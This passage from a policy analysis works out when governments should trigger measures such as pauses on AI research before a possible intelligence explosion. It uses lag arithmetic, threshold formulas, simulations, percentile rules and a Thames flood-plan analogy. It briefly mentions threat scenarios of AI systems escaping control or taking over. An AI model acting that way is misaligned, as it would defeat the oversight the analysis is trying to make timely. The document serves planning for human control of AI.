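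Critics can object that an automatic response will sometimes be wrong. The Langley fighters took off because of a mistaken report that American 11, the first plane to hit the World Trade Center, was still flying towards Washington. The military also tracked a Delta flight that nobody had hijacked. Monthly tests for a change in the pace of AI progress could raise at least one false alarm in nearly a quarter of years. A false alarm would interrupt useful research and might make officials less willing to believe the next alarm.

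The best way to limit the harm from false alarms is to keep the automatic measure small and temporary. If a false alarm every four years triggers a 30-day pause on expansion, the field loses an average of seven or eight days of expansion a year, while existing research continues. Officials can also require confirmation from a second indicator, if it is quick to measure. People should still make the decisions that are hard to reverse. The military did this with the Langley fighters, which took off quickly but did not have clearance to shoot when they reached Washington.

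Abuse is the more serious worry. Chan and colleagues warn that a badly written mechanism could let a government slow research at every company except one it favours. The Institute for Progress also wants to avoid a regulatory system that could concentrate power in a few companies. Legislators can reduce the risk by publishing the threshold in advance, applying it to every company above a certain size, and having the measure expire unless they renew it. An independent evaluator could confirm that the threshold has been crossed, so that neither the government nor the company controls the measurement.

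Even with these safeguards, the rule favours some companies over others. A pause that applies only to companies above the threshold lets their competitors catch up, while a pause for the whole industry preserves the leader's advantage. But a government without a rule can also abuse its power, and would have to improvise under pressure. Calomiris and Khan (2015), in *An Assessment of TARP Assistance to Financial Institutions*, suggest designing help for banks before the next crisis, when the design could be more thoughtful and less political. The Institute for Progress fears that without such planning, public anger over AI could produce crude measures such as a broad ban on new data centres.

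On balance, the case for pre-authorising a short pause is strong, because a mistaken pause would do little harm, while five months of deliberation could do a great deal. The case is much weaker for a long shutdown or for seizing a company's computers, because a false alarm would then do lasting harm and a government that wanted to misuse the power would have far more to gain.

### Estimates for a prepared and an unprepared government

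A prepared government here has legal authority over the companies, has a written plan that names the decision-makers, and has completed at least one drill. Its companies also label their research jobs. An unprepared government meets none of these conditions. The estimates cover a response within one country.

| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prepared: deliberation | 1 day | 2 weeks | 2 months |
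| Prepared: implementation | 1 week | 1 month | 3 months |
| Unprepared: deliberation | 3 weeks | 5 months | 3 years |
| Unprepared: implementation | 1 month | 6 months | 2 years |

The estimates of deliberation time for the prepared government are one day if a pause is pre-authorised, two weeks if leaders still have to approve an order their staff have already drafted, and two months if leaders doubt the report or a company challenges the order in court. Implementation time depends on the measure, which ranges from a pause on labelled jobs to a full reallocation of chips and staff.

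The low figures for the unprepared government come from the bank rescue and apply only if something has already gone visibly wrong. The middle figure for deliberation lies between the four months the EU has already spent on the Hugging Face incident and the six months from the Treasury's emergency plan to the rescue law. The middle figure for implementation is close to the upper limit for the switch to new cryptography. The high figures come from the AI Act and apply if the government needs an entirely new law and treats it like any other.

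Most governments are partly prepared, and they should choose figures separately for deliberation and implementation rather than average the two sets. A government with a good plan but no legal authority should use the unprepared figures for deliberation, as the Treasury's experience in 2008 suggests. If it has the authority but its companies have never labelled their research jobs, it should use the prepared figures for deliberation and the unprepared ones for implementation.

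## Doing the subtraction

### Adding up the total lag

Suppose a government with legal authority and a rehearsed plan wants to limit the use of AI in research before progress reaches ten times its present pace. Its threshold is a doubled pace. On the 17-month curve, monthly scores reveal the doubling after 3.7 months, and running and interpreting the tests takes another month. The finding needs three weeks to reach the right official, the decision takes two weeks, and the company needs a month to comply. If each step waits for the one before:

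L = 4.7 + 0.7 + 0.5 + 1.0 = 6.9 months

Some steps can overlap. If evaluators send officials a provisional finding while they are still checking it, the three weeks of reporting fall inside the month of interpretation. If the company starts preparing during the two weeks of deliberation, only half of its month remains when the order comes. Together, these overlaps reduce L to 5.7 months. However, provisional findings are wrong more often, and the company may prepare for an order that never comes. The first 3.7 months cannot overlap with anything, because there is nothing to report until the scores show a change.

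The safest way to find L is to put the steps on a calendar and measure the time from the crossing to the effect. A planner who instead adds up the delays and subtracts the overlaps can easily count the same two weeks twice.

L is much longer for an unprepared government. With quarterly reports, five months of deliberation and six months of implementation, it is 4.7 + 2.5 + 5 + 6, or 18.2 months. Progress reaches the tenfold pace 17.1 months after full automation, so research would have to cross this government's threshold about a month before full automation.

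### From months to a level

The time formula gives the month in which the pace reaches any multiple. If the end point is a pace of M, the pace must reach the threshold m at least L months earlier:

T(1 − 1/M) − T(1 − 1/m) = L

Dividing by T and rearranging gives:

1/m = 1/M + L/T

With M = 10, T = 19 months and L = 6 months, the right-hand side is 0.1 + 0.316 = 0.416, so m is 2.4. The table gives the highest usable threshold for other lags and for a slower and a faster acceleration.

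| Total lag L | T = 34 months (r = 1.2) | T = 19 months (r = 1.39) | T = 8.4 months (r = 2.09) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 5.3 | 3.9 | 2.2 |
| 6 months | 3.6 | 2.4 | 1.2 |
| 9 months | 2.7 | 1.7 | 1.4 months before full automation |
| 12 months | 2.2 | 1.4 | 4.4 months before full automation |
| 18 months | 1.6 | 0.9 months before full automation | 10.4 months before full automation |

The formula has no usable solution when L is longer than 0.9 × T, the wait from full automation to the tenfold pace. If T is 8.4 months, the wait is 7.6 months, so a 9-month lag has to begin 1.4 months before full automation.

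The threshold falls as the lag grows because a longer lag has to start earlier, when the pace is still low. The drop is smaller at longer lags. In the middle column, lengthening the lag from 3 to 4 months lowers the threshold from 3.9 to 3.2, while lengthening it from 12 to 13 months lowers it only from 1.4 to 1.3. With long lags, evaluators therefore have to tell apart paces that are almost the same.

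The calculation is circular because a lower threshold takes longer to detect, which increases the total delay, L. Suppose a government has the authority and the plan, but the company needs six months to comply. With the other delays unchanged, L is 11.9 months and the threshold is 1.4. But that L assumes the scores give a signal in 3.7 months, and even at a threshold of 1.5 they take 5.2. This raises L to 13.4 months and lowers the threshold to 1.2, which takes even longer to detect. On this curve, repeating the calculation never produces a stable threshold. A threshold of 1.5 makes the response 2.6 months late. Collecting scores from the day of full automation still leaves it slightly late, because they take more than nine months to give a signal.

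When a response is slow, evaluators therefore need an indicator they can read quickly, such as the share of research tasks that AI completes alone. If checking company records takes three weeks, L falls to about eight months. The share reaches any threshold before research is fully automated, so on the 17-month curve there are at least nine months to spare.

The thresholds can shift by a few tenths depending on what a doubling time of 4.5 months means. *The Singularity Has a Distribution* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2026) points out two possible meanings. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, T is 19 months. If 4.5 months describes only the growth rate on the first day, acceleration shortens the first doubling to 3.9 months and T is 16.65 months. The thresholds for lags of 6, 9 and 12 months then fall to 2.2, 1.6 and 1.2.

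The test that Anterola and colleagues propose measures the average pace over the previous three months, which is only 2.0 when the current pace reaches 2.4. A rule based on that test should therefore use 2.0 as its threshold, unless the planner has already included the averaging in the evaluation delay.

### Thresholds before full automation

In this model, m is the pace of progress divided by the pace at the moment of full automation. An acceleration measured today, while people still do much of the work, is a different quantity, so the table does not show that a company now progressing at 1.7 times its old pace has nine months left.

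The baselines may differ. In the earlier case, progress has already doubled by full automation, and 7.6 months remain from then until the pace is ten times today's. A lag of 6 months gives a threshold of 2.4 times today's pace. A lag of 9 months gives 1.7 times in the formula, but progress reaches that pace before full automation, where the formula does not apply. The planner can say only that research must cross the threshold 1.4 months before full automation.

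A rise in staff productivity also produces a smaller rise in research output, Cunningham and colleagues note, because labour is only one of the inputs. The gain may also fade. In its earlier model, the AI Futures Project assumed that if AI permanently doubled research productivity, the growth of software efficiency would permanently double too. It later corrected this, because new ideas get harder to find and part of the gain wears off.

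A faster pace does not establish whether a runaway has begun, as the estimate of the loop's strength showed. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026) adds that a runaway can at first be slow enough to look like ordinary progress, so it may begin before the pace reaches any threshold.

For these reasons, a threshold that must come before full automation should be a milestone of partial automation. The simplest is the share of research work that is automated. Chan and colleagues cite a share at Anthropic that rose from 1% to 26% between March and August 2026, so the odds (the automated share divided by the rest) doubled roughly every month. If that continues and 99% counts as full automation, full automation arrives around April 2027. For a 12-month lag on the fast curve, the table places the threshold 4.4 months earlier. The automated share at that point would be 81%.

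That figure is rough. If the 1% was rounded from a value between 0.5% and 1.5%, the threshold lies between 70% and 86%, and a careful planner would use 70%. Two data points are also too few to tell whether the odds will keep doubling. If the last few tasks are hard to automate, the threshold will turn out to be earlier than necessary, which is the better mistake. It is more dangerous if the share rises faster than expected. If the odds doubled every two weeks, the share 4.4 months before full automation would be below 20%.

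A named milestone could also serve as the threshold. The AI Futures Project tracks an "automated coder", an AI system that could replace an AI developer's entire coding staff while people still choose the direction of research. In December 2025 Eli Lifland, one of its forecasters, gave a 30% chance that superintelligence would follow within a year of that milestone and a 60% chance within three years. If he is right, a response that starts at the milestone and takes 12 months has about a 70% chance of arriving before superintelligence. Its chance of arriving before a tenfold pace would be lower if that pace came before superintelligence.

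A planner could also use the strength of the feedback loop itself, meaning how much research productivity rises with each point a model gains on Epoch's index. Cunningham and colleagues put this at about 9% per point, and a runaway needs 15%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would meet the condition if switching from one to the other made its research 15% more productive. A warning threshold would have to be lower, say 12%. This measure is closest to what planners want to know, but it is the hardest to obtain. The 9% comes from spreading the fourfold gain that Anthropic staff reported over the 16 index points between two models released more than a year apart. An average over such a long period is little help in judging whether the latest point was worth 9% or 20%.

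### Replacing single numbers with ranges

A threshold that works for the central estimates may fail for slightly worse ones. A simulation can show how often. Each run has four steps:

1. Draw r and the length of the first doubling from their ranges. If r is above 1, calculate T. If not, record that no runaway occurred and start again.
2. Draw the four delays, put them on the calendar and read off L.
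3. Calculate the time that the threshold leaves, T(1/m − 1/M).
4. Count the response as in time if L is no longer than that.

After 10,000 simulated runaways, the share of successes is an estimate of the chance that the response will arrive in time. If the share is too low, the planner lowers m and runs the simulation again. With so many runs, the sampling error is at most half a percentage point, so nearly all the uncertainty comes from the ranges the planner chose.

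The window needs a range even when r is known. Li and colleagues replace the smooth growth equation with improvements that arrive at random times, more frequently as the software gets better. With r at its central estimate and each improvement doubling software quality, the pace becomes infinite after 19 months on average, but the middle 90% of cases run from 9.7 to 31.9 months. If each improvement adds only 1%, that range narrows to between 15.5 and 17.9 months. Nobody knows which size is realistic, and Li and colleagues present the figures as illustrations, not forecasts. In their model, the uncertainty about the remaining time stays the same fraction of that time however long one waits.

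Planners should describe the window with medians and other percentiles, because averages are useless for it. When r may lie just above 1, a few runs take so long that the true average is infinite, and the calculated average keeps rising as the planner adds runs. For one plausible range of r, Li and colleagues found that the median time to reach an infinite pace among the runaways was 17.3 months, but 15% of cases took more than five years and 7% took more than ten.

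Setting the threshold from medians can also make the response late half the time. In a simplified version of the simulation, T has a median of 16 months and a 5% chance of being below 8, which roughly matches the earlier results for runaways. L has a median of 6 months and a 5% chance of exceeding 12. The two are independent, and the logarithm of each follows a bell curve. The response is in time whenever L/T is at most 1/m − 1/M. The two medians give 6/16 = 0.375, so with M = 10 the threshold is 1/0.475, or 2.1. But L/T is above 0.375 in half of all cases, and in those cases the response is late.

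Lowering the threshold to 1.5 raises the chance of responding in time to 76%, and lowering it to 1.2 raises the chance to 87%. Even a response that starts at full automation succeeds in only 93% of cases, so a planner who wants 95% has to use a milestone of partial automation.

A planner who adds up the medians of delays that sometimes run very long can expect, at best, a 50% chance of responding in time. Suppose each of the four delays has a median of 1.5 months and follows an exponential distribution, in which most delays are short and a few are many times longer. The medians add up to 6 months, but the median of the total is 7.9 months, because four delays give four chances of a long one. If the planner allows exactly 6 months, the response is in time only 30% of the time.

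One uncertain input can largely determine the result. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) notes that a single parameter in the AI Futures Project's model could move the date of the automated coder from 2028 to 2049. It is therefore worth changing one range at a time before trusting the threshold, to see which range affects it most.

### When the delays depend on the speed

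The simplified version treated L and T as independent, and they probably aren't. A fast speed-up could lengthen the delays. Evaluators would have more models to test, and the tests would become harder to build. For METR's task-length measure, for example, longer tasks cost more to create and to calibrate with human trials. In December 2025 Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project worried that METR would basically give up on the measure by 2027. Officials could also respond more slowly because they would be dealing with several AI emergencies at once.

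Other effects work in the opposite direction. A sharper acceleration stands out from the noise sooner, and better AI tools could help evaluators build tests, check results and draft reports. The table shows how both possibilities affect the simplified simulation, with correlations of −0.5 and +0.5 between the logarithms of L and T.

| Threshold m | Fast speed-ups have longer delays | Independent | Fast speed-ups have shorter delays |
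|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 26% | 21% | 13% |
| 2 | 54% | 54% | 56% |
| 1.5 | 71% | 76% | 84% |
| 1.2 | 82% | 87% | 94% |
| 1 (full automation) | 88% | 93% | 98% |

The relationship between the pace of speed-ups and the length of delays hardly affects the threshold near even odds of responding in time, so testing only the median case will not reveal its importance to a planner who wants to be fairly sure. For a 90% chance, the threshold is about 1.3 if fast speed-ups come with shorter delays and 1.1 if the two are independent. If fast speed-ups come with longer delays, no threshold after full automation is low enough.

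The time left to respond also depends on the size of individual improvements. Li and colleagues imagine an ideal observer who sees every improvement as it happens, knows the old pace and knows exactly what acceleration to look for. If improvements come in steps of 1%, this observer needs 6.6 months on average to tell acceleration from steady growth with a 5% chance of error, which leaves about 10 months. If each improvement doubles software quality, the observer needs 17.3 months on average, which leaves only 1.7 months. The prepared government needs 2.2 months for reporting, deliberation and implementation, so it would usually be late. Progress in large steps therefore makes very short windows more likely and acceleration harder to recognise.

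METR's small simulation of research automation draws every basic parameter independently, which keeps the 8-parameter model easy to understand. The AI Futures Project's 33-parameter model links how quickly AI gets better at coding with how quickly it gets better at choosing research directions. The feedback after full automation is at least as strong as in the group's earlier *AI 2027* model in 17% of all simulated paths, but in 35% of those that reach superhuman coding in 2027. A planner who expects early automation should therefore use shorter windows. Kokotajlo is not sure the link is real, because a later start would give developers time to accumulate much more computing power, which could make the eventual speed-up faster.

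Modeling the causes of dependence is better than guessing a correlation. The simulation can use the same curve that produced T to calculate the time needed for a signal. It can also add an evaluation queue that grows with the number of new models, and shorten the interpretation step by the time AI tools have saved so far. If the planner cannot estimate these effects, the left-hand column of the table is the prudent choice.

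### Several tiers

One threshold has to serve for both cheap and costly measures, which have different lags and should not start at the same time. With several tiers, each measure gets its own threshold. The end point for the lower tier is then the moment when research crosses the upper one, because the preparations must be complete by then. If m₂ is the upper threshold and L₁ is the total lag of the preparations:

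1/m₁ = 1/m₂ + L₁/T

Suppose the upper tier limits the use of AI in research and has a lag of 6 months, which puts m₂ at 2.4 on the 17-month curve. At the lower tier, officials start drafting the order and the company starts labeling its research jobs. Together with measurement and reporting, this takes another 6 months, so the lower threshold is 1.4. A pace of 1.4 is hard to measure, so it makes sense to define the lower tier by the share of research that is automated and use pace only for the upper tier.

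The lower tier will produce more false alarms because it lies closer to normal conditions. It should therefore trigger only harmless measures, such as giving outside evaluators access or running a drill. Waiting for a second indicator is worthwhile only at the upper tier.

If progress comes in large steps, a single new model could cross both tiers at once. The plan should say that officials then start the upper-tier response immediately, even if the preparations are incomplete. Otherwise an agency might insist on finishing the lower-tier response first, adding a delay that a single threshold would not have caused.

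### When the date has already passed

Sometimes the calculation gives a date in the past. The unprepared government, with its lag of 18.2 months, would need a threshold 10.6 months before full automation on the fast curve. If the odds of automation keep doubling monthly, the share at that point is about 5%. On the same trend, Anthropic passed that level in late May or June 2026.

Choosing a later end point gives a planner little extra time, because on the fast curve a twentyfold pace comes less than two weeks after a tenfold one. A slower curve adds more time on paper, but only new evidence about the speed of research can justify choosing it.

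Shortening a delay helps more. The table starts from the unprepared government and adds one improvement at a time.

| Improvement | Total lag | Threshold with T = 19 months | Threshold with T = 8.4 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18.2 months | 1.1 months before full automation | 10.6 months before full automation |
| Reports arrive in three weeks | 16.4 months | 1.04 | 8.8 months before full automation |
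| Officials have authority and a drafted order | 11.9 months | 1.4 | 4.3 months before full automation |
| The company can comply in a month | 6.9 months | 2.2 | 1.1 |

The table keeps the evaluation delay at 4.7 months, which makes the thresholds near 1 look better than they are. Faster reporting is probably the easiest reform but saves the least time. Legal authority and preparation inside the company save about five months each. On the fast curve, the government needs all three improvements to move the threshold past full automation. If it also replaces the progress index with company records, it saves about four more months.

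Officials may also be able to pause labelled jobs, which is quicker than moving chips and staff to other work. A pause may achieve less, but officials can use it to gain time for the slower measure.

Even these changes are not enough for some responses. Li and colleagues give a rule based on the current doubling time of software quality instead of a date. It assumes the central estimate of r and improvements that each double software quality. To have a 95% chance of being in place before the pace becomes infinite, a response that takes 12 months has to start while the expected doubling time is still at least 5.6 months. Their model starts at full automation with a doubling time of 4.5 months, so this response has to begin earlier, while people are still doing part of the research. A 6-month response can wait until the doubling time has fallen to 2.8 months.

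The remaining option is to act now, treating the threshold as already crossed, so that officials don't have to wait for anyone to measure or report the crossing. For the unprepared government, this removes 7.2 of the 18.2 months and leaves 11, which it can shorten further by drafting the order while the company labels its jobs. Acting now means starting the slowest step today, usually the legislation or the company's preparations, and adopting a small temporary limit if the remaining steps would still finish too late. It doesn't have to mean stopping research at once. Because the government would be acting without the evidence the threshold was supposed to provide, its first measures should be easy to reverse.

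## Planning for the median or the fast tail

The subtraction rule uses a single window, but a forecast gives a range. Among the modelled runaways, half reach the tenfold pace within 14 months of full automation, and the fastest 5% within 7.4 months. If the total lag is six months, planning for the median requires research to cross the threshold by month 8, and the response is then late in half of all runaways. Planning for the fast tail moves the crossing to month 1.4, which makes the response more than six months early in the median runaway. The choice depends on how much harm a late response would do compared with an early one.

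### The percentile rule

Suppose each month by which the response comes late costs b, and each month by which it comes early costs h. The unit does not matter, because only the ratio affects the answer. Let p be the chance that the response is late under the current plan. Moving the plan one month earlier saves b in the late cases and adds h in all the others, so the expected gain is:

p × b − (1 − p) × h

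The planner should keep moving the date earlier while this is positive and stop when it reaches zero, which happens at:

p = h / (h + b)

Economists call this the newsvendor problem, after a seller who must order newspapers before knowing how many customers will come. If being a month late is as bad as being a month early, p is one half and the planner plans for the median. If being a month late is 19 times as bad, p is 1/20 and the planner plans for the fastest 5%. The table applies the rule to the modelled runaways with a lag of six months, counting all dates from full automation.

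| Cost of a month late ÷ cost of a month early | Accepted chance of being late | Tenfold pace after | Latest crossing date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 14 months | Month 8 |
| 3 | 25% | 10 months | Month 4 |
| 9 | 10% | 8.2 months | Month 2.2 |
| 19 | 5% | 7.4 months | Month 1.4 |
| 99 | 1% | 6.5 months | Month 0.5 |

The date changes a great deal as the ratio goes from 1 to 9, but very little after that. Two people who put the ratio at 19 and 99 would choose dates less than a month apart, so they can agree on a plan without first settling how bad a runaway would be.

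The rule is exact when the threshold is a date but only approximate when it is a level of the acceleration multiple, m. Lowering the level adds more months of warning on a slow curve than on a fast one, because the pace takes longer to climb, so the extra months fall mostly in cases where the response was already early. With the ranges used earlier for the window and the lag, a ratio of 19 gives a threshold of about 1.07, and the response is then late in 9% of runaways instead of 5%.

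### If lateness is a single loss, or some cases are out of reach

Some losses are a fixed amount, B, however late the response is. Once someone has stolen a model's weights, for example, responding three months late is no worse than responding one month late. Waiting another month saves h but incurs B if the latest useful date falls within that month. The planner should therefore start when the chance that the date falls within the next month, given that it has not yet passed, rises to h/B.

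If B equals 20 months of early restraint, the critical chance is 5% a month. In the modelled runaways, research then crosses the threshold about a month after full automation, and the response is late in 3% of cases. If B equals 100 months, research has to cross the threshold at full automation. If B is less than about nine months, waiting is always better, because the monthly chance never rises much above 10%. These figures assume that officials would lift the restraint once a runaway proved slow. Otherwise, a few extremely slow runaways would account for most of the months of early restraint.

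The rule also changes if the response can achieve nothing in the fastest cases. Let u be the share of runaways that are out of reach in this way. Starting earlier in those cases costs h and saves nothing, so the accepted chance of being late becomes:

p = u + h / (h + b)

With a ratio of 19 and 5% of runaways out of reach, the planner uses the fastest 10% and moves the crossing from month 1.4 to month 2.2. If 20% are out of reach, the crossing moves to month 4. But the share out of reach, u, depends on the planner's own lag. The unprepared government described earlier, with a lag of 18.2 months, would be too late in about 65% of runaways even if it started at full automation. Before excluding that many cases, it should check how many it could respond to in time by shortening its lag.

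### The case for the fast tail

A ratio of 10 or more is easy to defend. A company that limits its research six months too soon loses some progress but can then resume. If a government acts six months too late, it may face AI systems that have already escaped, or a company that no longer has to obey it. Chan and colleagues add that AI may speed up attacks more than defences. It could help design both viruses and vaccines, but a virus spreads by itself, while people have to make vaccines and give them to patients one by one.

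*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* argues that a rapid speed-up would bring a series of hard-to-reverse decisions too quickly for institutions to learn by trial and error. Some remedies, such as agreements to share power, are feasible only before the speed-up, so a government that isn't ready by then loses those options as well as time.

Planning for fast cases also allows for errors in the model. The 7.4-month figure comes from varying only r, with the first doubling of software quality fixed at 4.5 months. If that doubling takes 3.6 months, the fastest 5% of runaways reach the tenfold pace within 5.9 months, so a six-month response has to start at about the time of full automation.

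More research may not narrow the range in time. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) reports on an expert workshop that the research centre CSET held in July 2025. The participants disagreed about whether AI progress was more likely to accelerate or level off. Their views rested on different assumptions about how AI research works, so new data on automation might not settle the disagreement. The report concludes that an extreme intelligence explosion may be hard either to detect or to rule out in advance.

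Delaney's *What timelines to act on* offers two more arguments. They are about how soon advanced AI arrives, but they also apply to windows, which measure how fast it improves afterwards. The first is that danger is concentrated in the fast cases. If the overall risk of catastrophe is low, much of it probably comes from worlds where AI arrives unusually early, so the median timeline among those that end in catastrophe might be at the 20th percentile of all timelines. The second is that it is easier to relax a plan made for a short timeline than to speed up a plan made for a long one. A commenter on the philosopher Toby Ord's essay *Broad Timelines* similarly expects work aimed at short timelines to remain useful if timelines turn out to be long, and thinks this is less true of work aimed at long timelines if they turn out to be short.

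Some forecasters don't consider the fast case a tail. Cotra's naive extrapolation reaches superintelligence within a year, and she calls METR's assessment of Anthropic the most important update about AI risk in the last couple of years. If she is right, a plan based on the older median is late in most cases.

### The case for a middle estimate

Restraining AI early gives up more progress than the number of months suggests. In the median runaway, a limit that takes effect at month 7.4 comes 6.6 months before the tenfold pace. Without the limit, AI would make about 25 months of progress in that time, measured at today's rate. Some of that progress would have gone into medicine and other useful technology. The Institute for Progress warns against deciding lightly to slow AI, citing cures for diseases and faster economic growth.

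Supporters of planning for the fast tail can reply that these 25 months are also the dangerous ones, and that a limit need not stop progress. Under the "pacing" that the Institute for Progress proposes, AI capabilities might still improve much faster than they do now. A limit that held research at three times today's pace would give up only about five of the 25 months, since 6.6 months at that pace would produce about 20 months of progress.

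Being late may also do less harm than a ratio of 10 implies. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that AI could become superhuman in a few fields long before it does so in general, which would give society more time. Even generally superhuman AI would have to wait for experiments, supply chains and regulators. A tenfold speedup in software might therefore do little immediate harm, and a response a month or two later could still work.

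Another objection is that the fast tail is the least reliable part of the model. In a runaway just fast enough to rank among the fastest 5%, the first doubling takes 4.5 months, the second two months and the third four weeks. The minimum length of a research round, which Ord discusses in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, therefore matters most in these cases. He also describes growth that is faster than exponential but never becomes infinite. If no doubling can take less than two months, the pace in this runaway levels off at 2.25 times its starting value and never reaches ten times.

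That is a serious objection to the 7.4-month figure, but it only partly undermines the case for planning on a fast runaway. The model also leaves out the initial jump when a huge AI workforce replaces a few thousand researchers, and that jump would shorten the window. A planner can distrust the exact percentile and still think windows of under a year are likely enough to matter.

Frequent alarms are another drawback of planning for the fast tail, because a threshold set for the fastest 5% of runaways comes early in 19 out of 20. Officials who see research cross it several times without visible harm may ignore the next alarm. They are more likely to keep trusting the alarm if it means they should prepare than if it means a runaway has begun.

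A planner who takes fast scenarios seriously might still do more good by preparing for slower ones. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) compares scenarios in which AI research is fully automated by the end of 2027, 2035 and 2045. It defines leverage as a strategy's expected impact in a given scenario, leaving aside how likely that scenario is. Preventing an AI takeover is worth more if the future that follows is good, so its two contributors estimated how good the future would be in each scenario without a takeover. The resulting value was 29% higher for 2035 than for 2027 on one set of estimates and 54% higher on the other, mainly because very early automation makes extreme concentration of power more likely.

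By these figures, reducing the risk of takeover by 1 percentage point in the 2035 scenario does as much good as reducing it by about 1.3 to 1.5 points in the 2027 scenario. Forethought thinks that researchers and policymakers who can start work at once may be able to reduce the risk by that much more in the 2027 scenario. Funders probably can't, because they would struggle to spend large sums well in so little time, so they should concentrate on scenarios nearer 2035. For work on improving the future after a takeover has been avoided, Forethought favours timelines of ten years or more.

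The same reasoning suggests different plans for different governments. A government with legal authority and a rehearsed plan can help most in the fast cases, like the researchers who can start at once. A government that still needs a law is more like the funders. It can do little in a seven-month window, and its effort is probably more useful in slower runaways, for which Forethought also expects institutions to have more warning.

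The numbers are weak, though. Forethought calls the analysis a rough research note and says that estimates made on a different day could easily have put the 2027 scenario ahead. The lesson that depends less on them is that a planner should consider both how bad each case is and what the response can achieve in it.

Delaney weighs similar considerations and settles on roughly the 30th percentile of timelines. Applied to the window, that percentile would put the crossing at month 4.6 and imply that being a month late is 2.3 times as bad as being a month early. That ratio seems too low for a cheap or temporary measure. It is more reasonable for one that shuts down much of an industry.

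### When a runaway is less likely than not

Some people doubt that a runaway will happen at all. In *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Salvaggio (2026) argues that recent gains are concentrated in tasks whose answers a computer can check, such as coding and mathematics. He cites a study from the summer in which AI agents worked on research questions from unpublished conference papers. The researchers who wrote the papers graded the results. The agents could build the experiments but persisted with approaches that had obviously failed.

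The Institute for Progress cites a contrary result. On an open problem in AI safety, Anthropic's models improved performance by 97%, while two human researchers with a similar time budget of five to seven days improved it by 23%. But the problem had a numerical score, so it resembles the tasks on which Salvaggio expects AI to do well.

Researchers were divided even before these results. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Are we close to an intelligence explosion*, 53% of respondents to a 2023 survey thought an intelligence explosion was at least 50% likely. Some well-informed people also expect long timelines. Ord's *Broad Timelines* gives the example of Ege Erdil, a co-founder of Epoch AI, whose median date for the full automation of remote work is 2045.

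If the chance of a runaway is below one half, the median window across all cases is "never". A planner who relied on that median would never respond, however terrible a runaway might be. The percentile rule avoids this mistake if the planner keeps the window for runaways and includes their probability, q, separately. Let F be the share of runaways in which the response is late. Starting a month earlier saves b in a fraction qF of all cases and costs h in the rest, so the best plan has:

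F = h / (q × (h + b))

With q at 20% and a ratio of 19, F is 25%. The planner uses the fastest quarter of runaways and puts the crossing at month 4 instead of month 1.4. When the ratio is below (1 − q)/q, F would exceed 1 and the rule has no solution. With q at 20%, early restraint therefore makes sense only if acting a month late does more than four times as much harm as acting a month early.

This calculation treats the start as a calendar date. A threshold works better than a date because research that never speeds up never crosses it, and so triggers no restraint. A crossing is also evidence of a runaway. Suppose research crosses the threshold in 90% of runaways and in 30% of the cases where acceleration later fades. If the chance of a runaway was 20% before the crossing, it is 0.18/(0.18 + 0.24), or 43%, afterward. This higher chance lowers the minimum ratio from 4 to 1.3, and at a ratio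 of 19 the planner uses the fastest 12% of runaways.

The calculation changes again if a measure expires after a fixed time. A 30-day pause loses the same 30 days whenever it starts, so cases where acceleration fades count against pausing at all but do not affect when the pause should start. The sceptics' doubts are therefore a good reason to prefer short measures but a poor reason to delay them.

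### The Thames Estuary flood plan

London's flood planners faced a similar choice. The Thames Barrier, a row of movable gates across the river, protects the city from tidal floods. Its eventual replacement will take decades to plan and build, and nobody knows exactly how fast the sea will rise. The Thames Estuary 2100 plan, published in 2012, deals with this by counting back from the point when the replacement will be needed.

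In *Adapting flood risk management for an uncertain future*, the indicator is a measure such as sea-level rise, the end point is the date when the existing defences will no longer be enough, and the lag is the time needed for planning and construction. Planners keep monitoring the indicator. If it departs significantly from the plan's assumptions, they review the dates and, if necessary, switch to another option.

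They also worked out what they would do if the sea rose much faster than expected, but they did not build for that case at once, because it would have cost a great deal and might have proved unnecessary. British researchers still separate the expected rise from the extreme case. Xinhua's *Half million more people in Britain could face flooding risks this century* (2026) describes a study by the Met Office and the University of Bristol that projects a rise of 1.2 to 1.8 metres by 2300. In the study's "reasonable worst-case scenario", ice sheets become unstable and the sea rises by more than 15 metres.

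The plan's first full review lengthened the estimated delays. The Environment Agency's *Major updates to Thames Estuary 2100 from 2012 to 2023* explains that the barrier's replacement still has to work by 2070, but the deadline for choosing it moved from 2050 to 2040 to leave enough time for planning and approval. That increased the lag between choosing the replacement and having it work from 20 years to 30. For defences downstream of the barrier, the agency raised the planning time from 5 years to between 10 and 15. It also brought the deadline for raising upstream defences forward from 2065 to 2050.

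The end point may also have moved. *Новую плотину через Темзу придется построить на 20 лет раньше, пишут СМИ* (RIA Novosti, August 2026) relayed a Financial Times report that Britain will have to build the new barrier 20 years earlier because of climate change. If that means 2050 instead of 2070, a 30-year lag puts the latest useful decision date in 2020. That date would already have passed, even though the plan had counted back carefully.

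Two lessons carry over to AI. The first is that a government that has never paused AI research should expect its initial estimate of the lag to be too short, since experienced planners working on a familiar kind of project underestimated theirs by a third in one case and by half or more in another. If a six-month lag turns out to be nine, the crossing date for the fastest 5% of runaways moves from 1.4 months after full automation to 1.6 months before it. The second lesson is to spend a little early to keep the expensive options open. The Environment Agency's *Funding Thames Estuary 2100* puts the cost of the work from 2023 to 2100 at about £16.2 billion. That work includes securing land for future defences, which stops others from building on the site without committing anyone to a particular barrier.

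The Thames planners also have advantages that AI planners lack. They have about a century of sea-level records, and the study in Xinhua's report projects a rise of between 0.4 and 0.6 metres by 2100, a far narrower range than the range for r. A year-long review uses up little of a 30-year lag, while a review of AI progress can take as long as the whole fast window. The plan also doesn't affect how fast the sea rises, whereas a company that knows where the threshold lies may slow its reporting or rush to finish a project before research crosses it.

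### Cheap steps for the fast tail, costly steps for a middle estimate

The percentile rule can set a different date for each part of the response. Drafting an order costs very little per month, while limiting AI research may cost billions, so h is much lower for drafting. If a month's delay in either would make the response a month late, b is the same for both. The rule then sets the date for drafting by the fast tail and the date for the limit by a later percentile.

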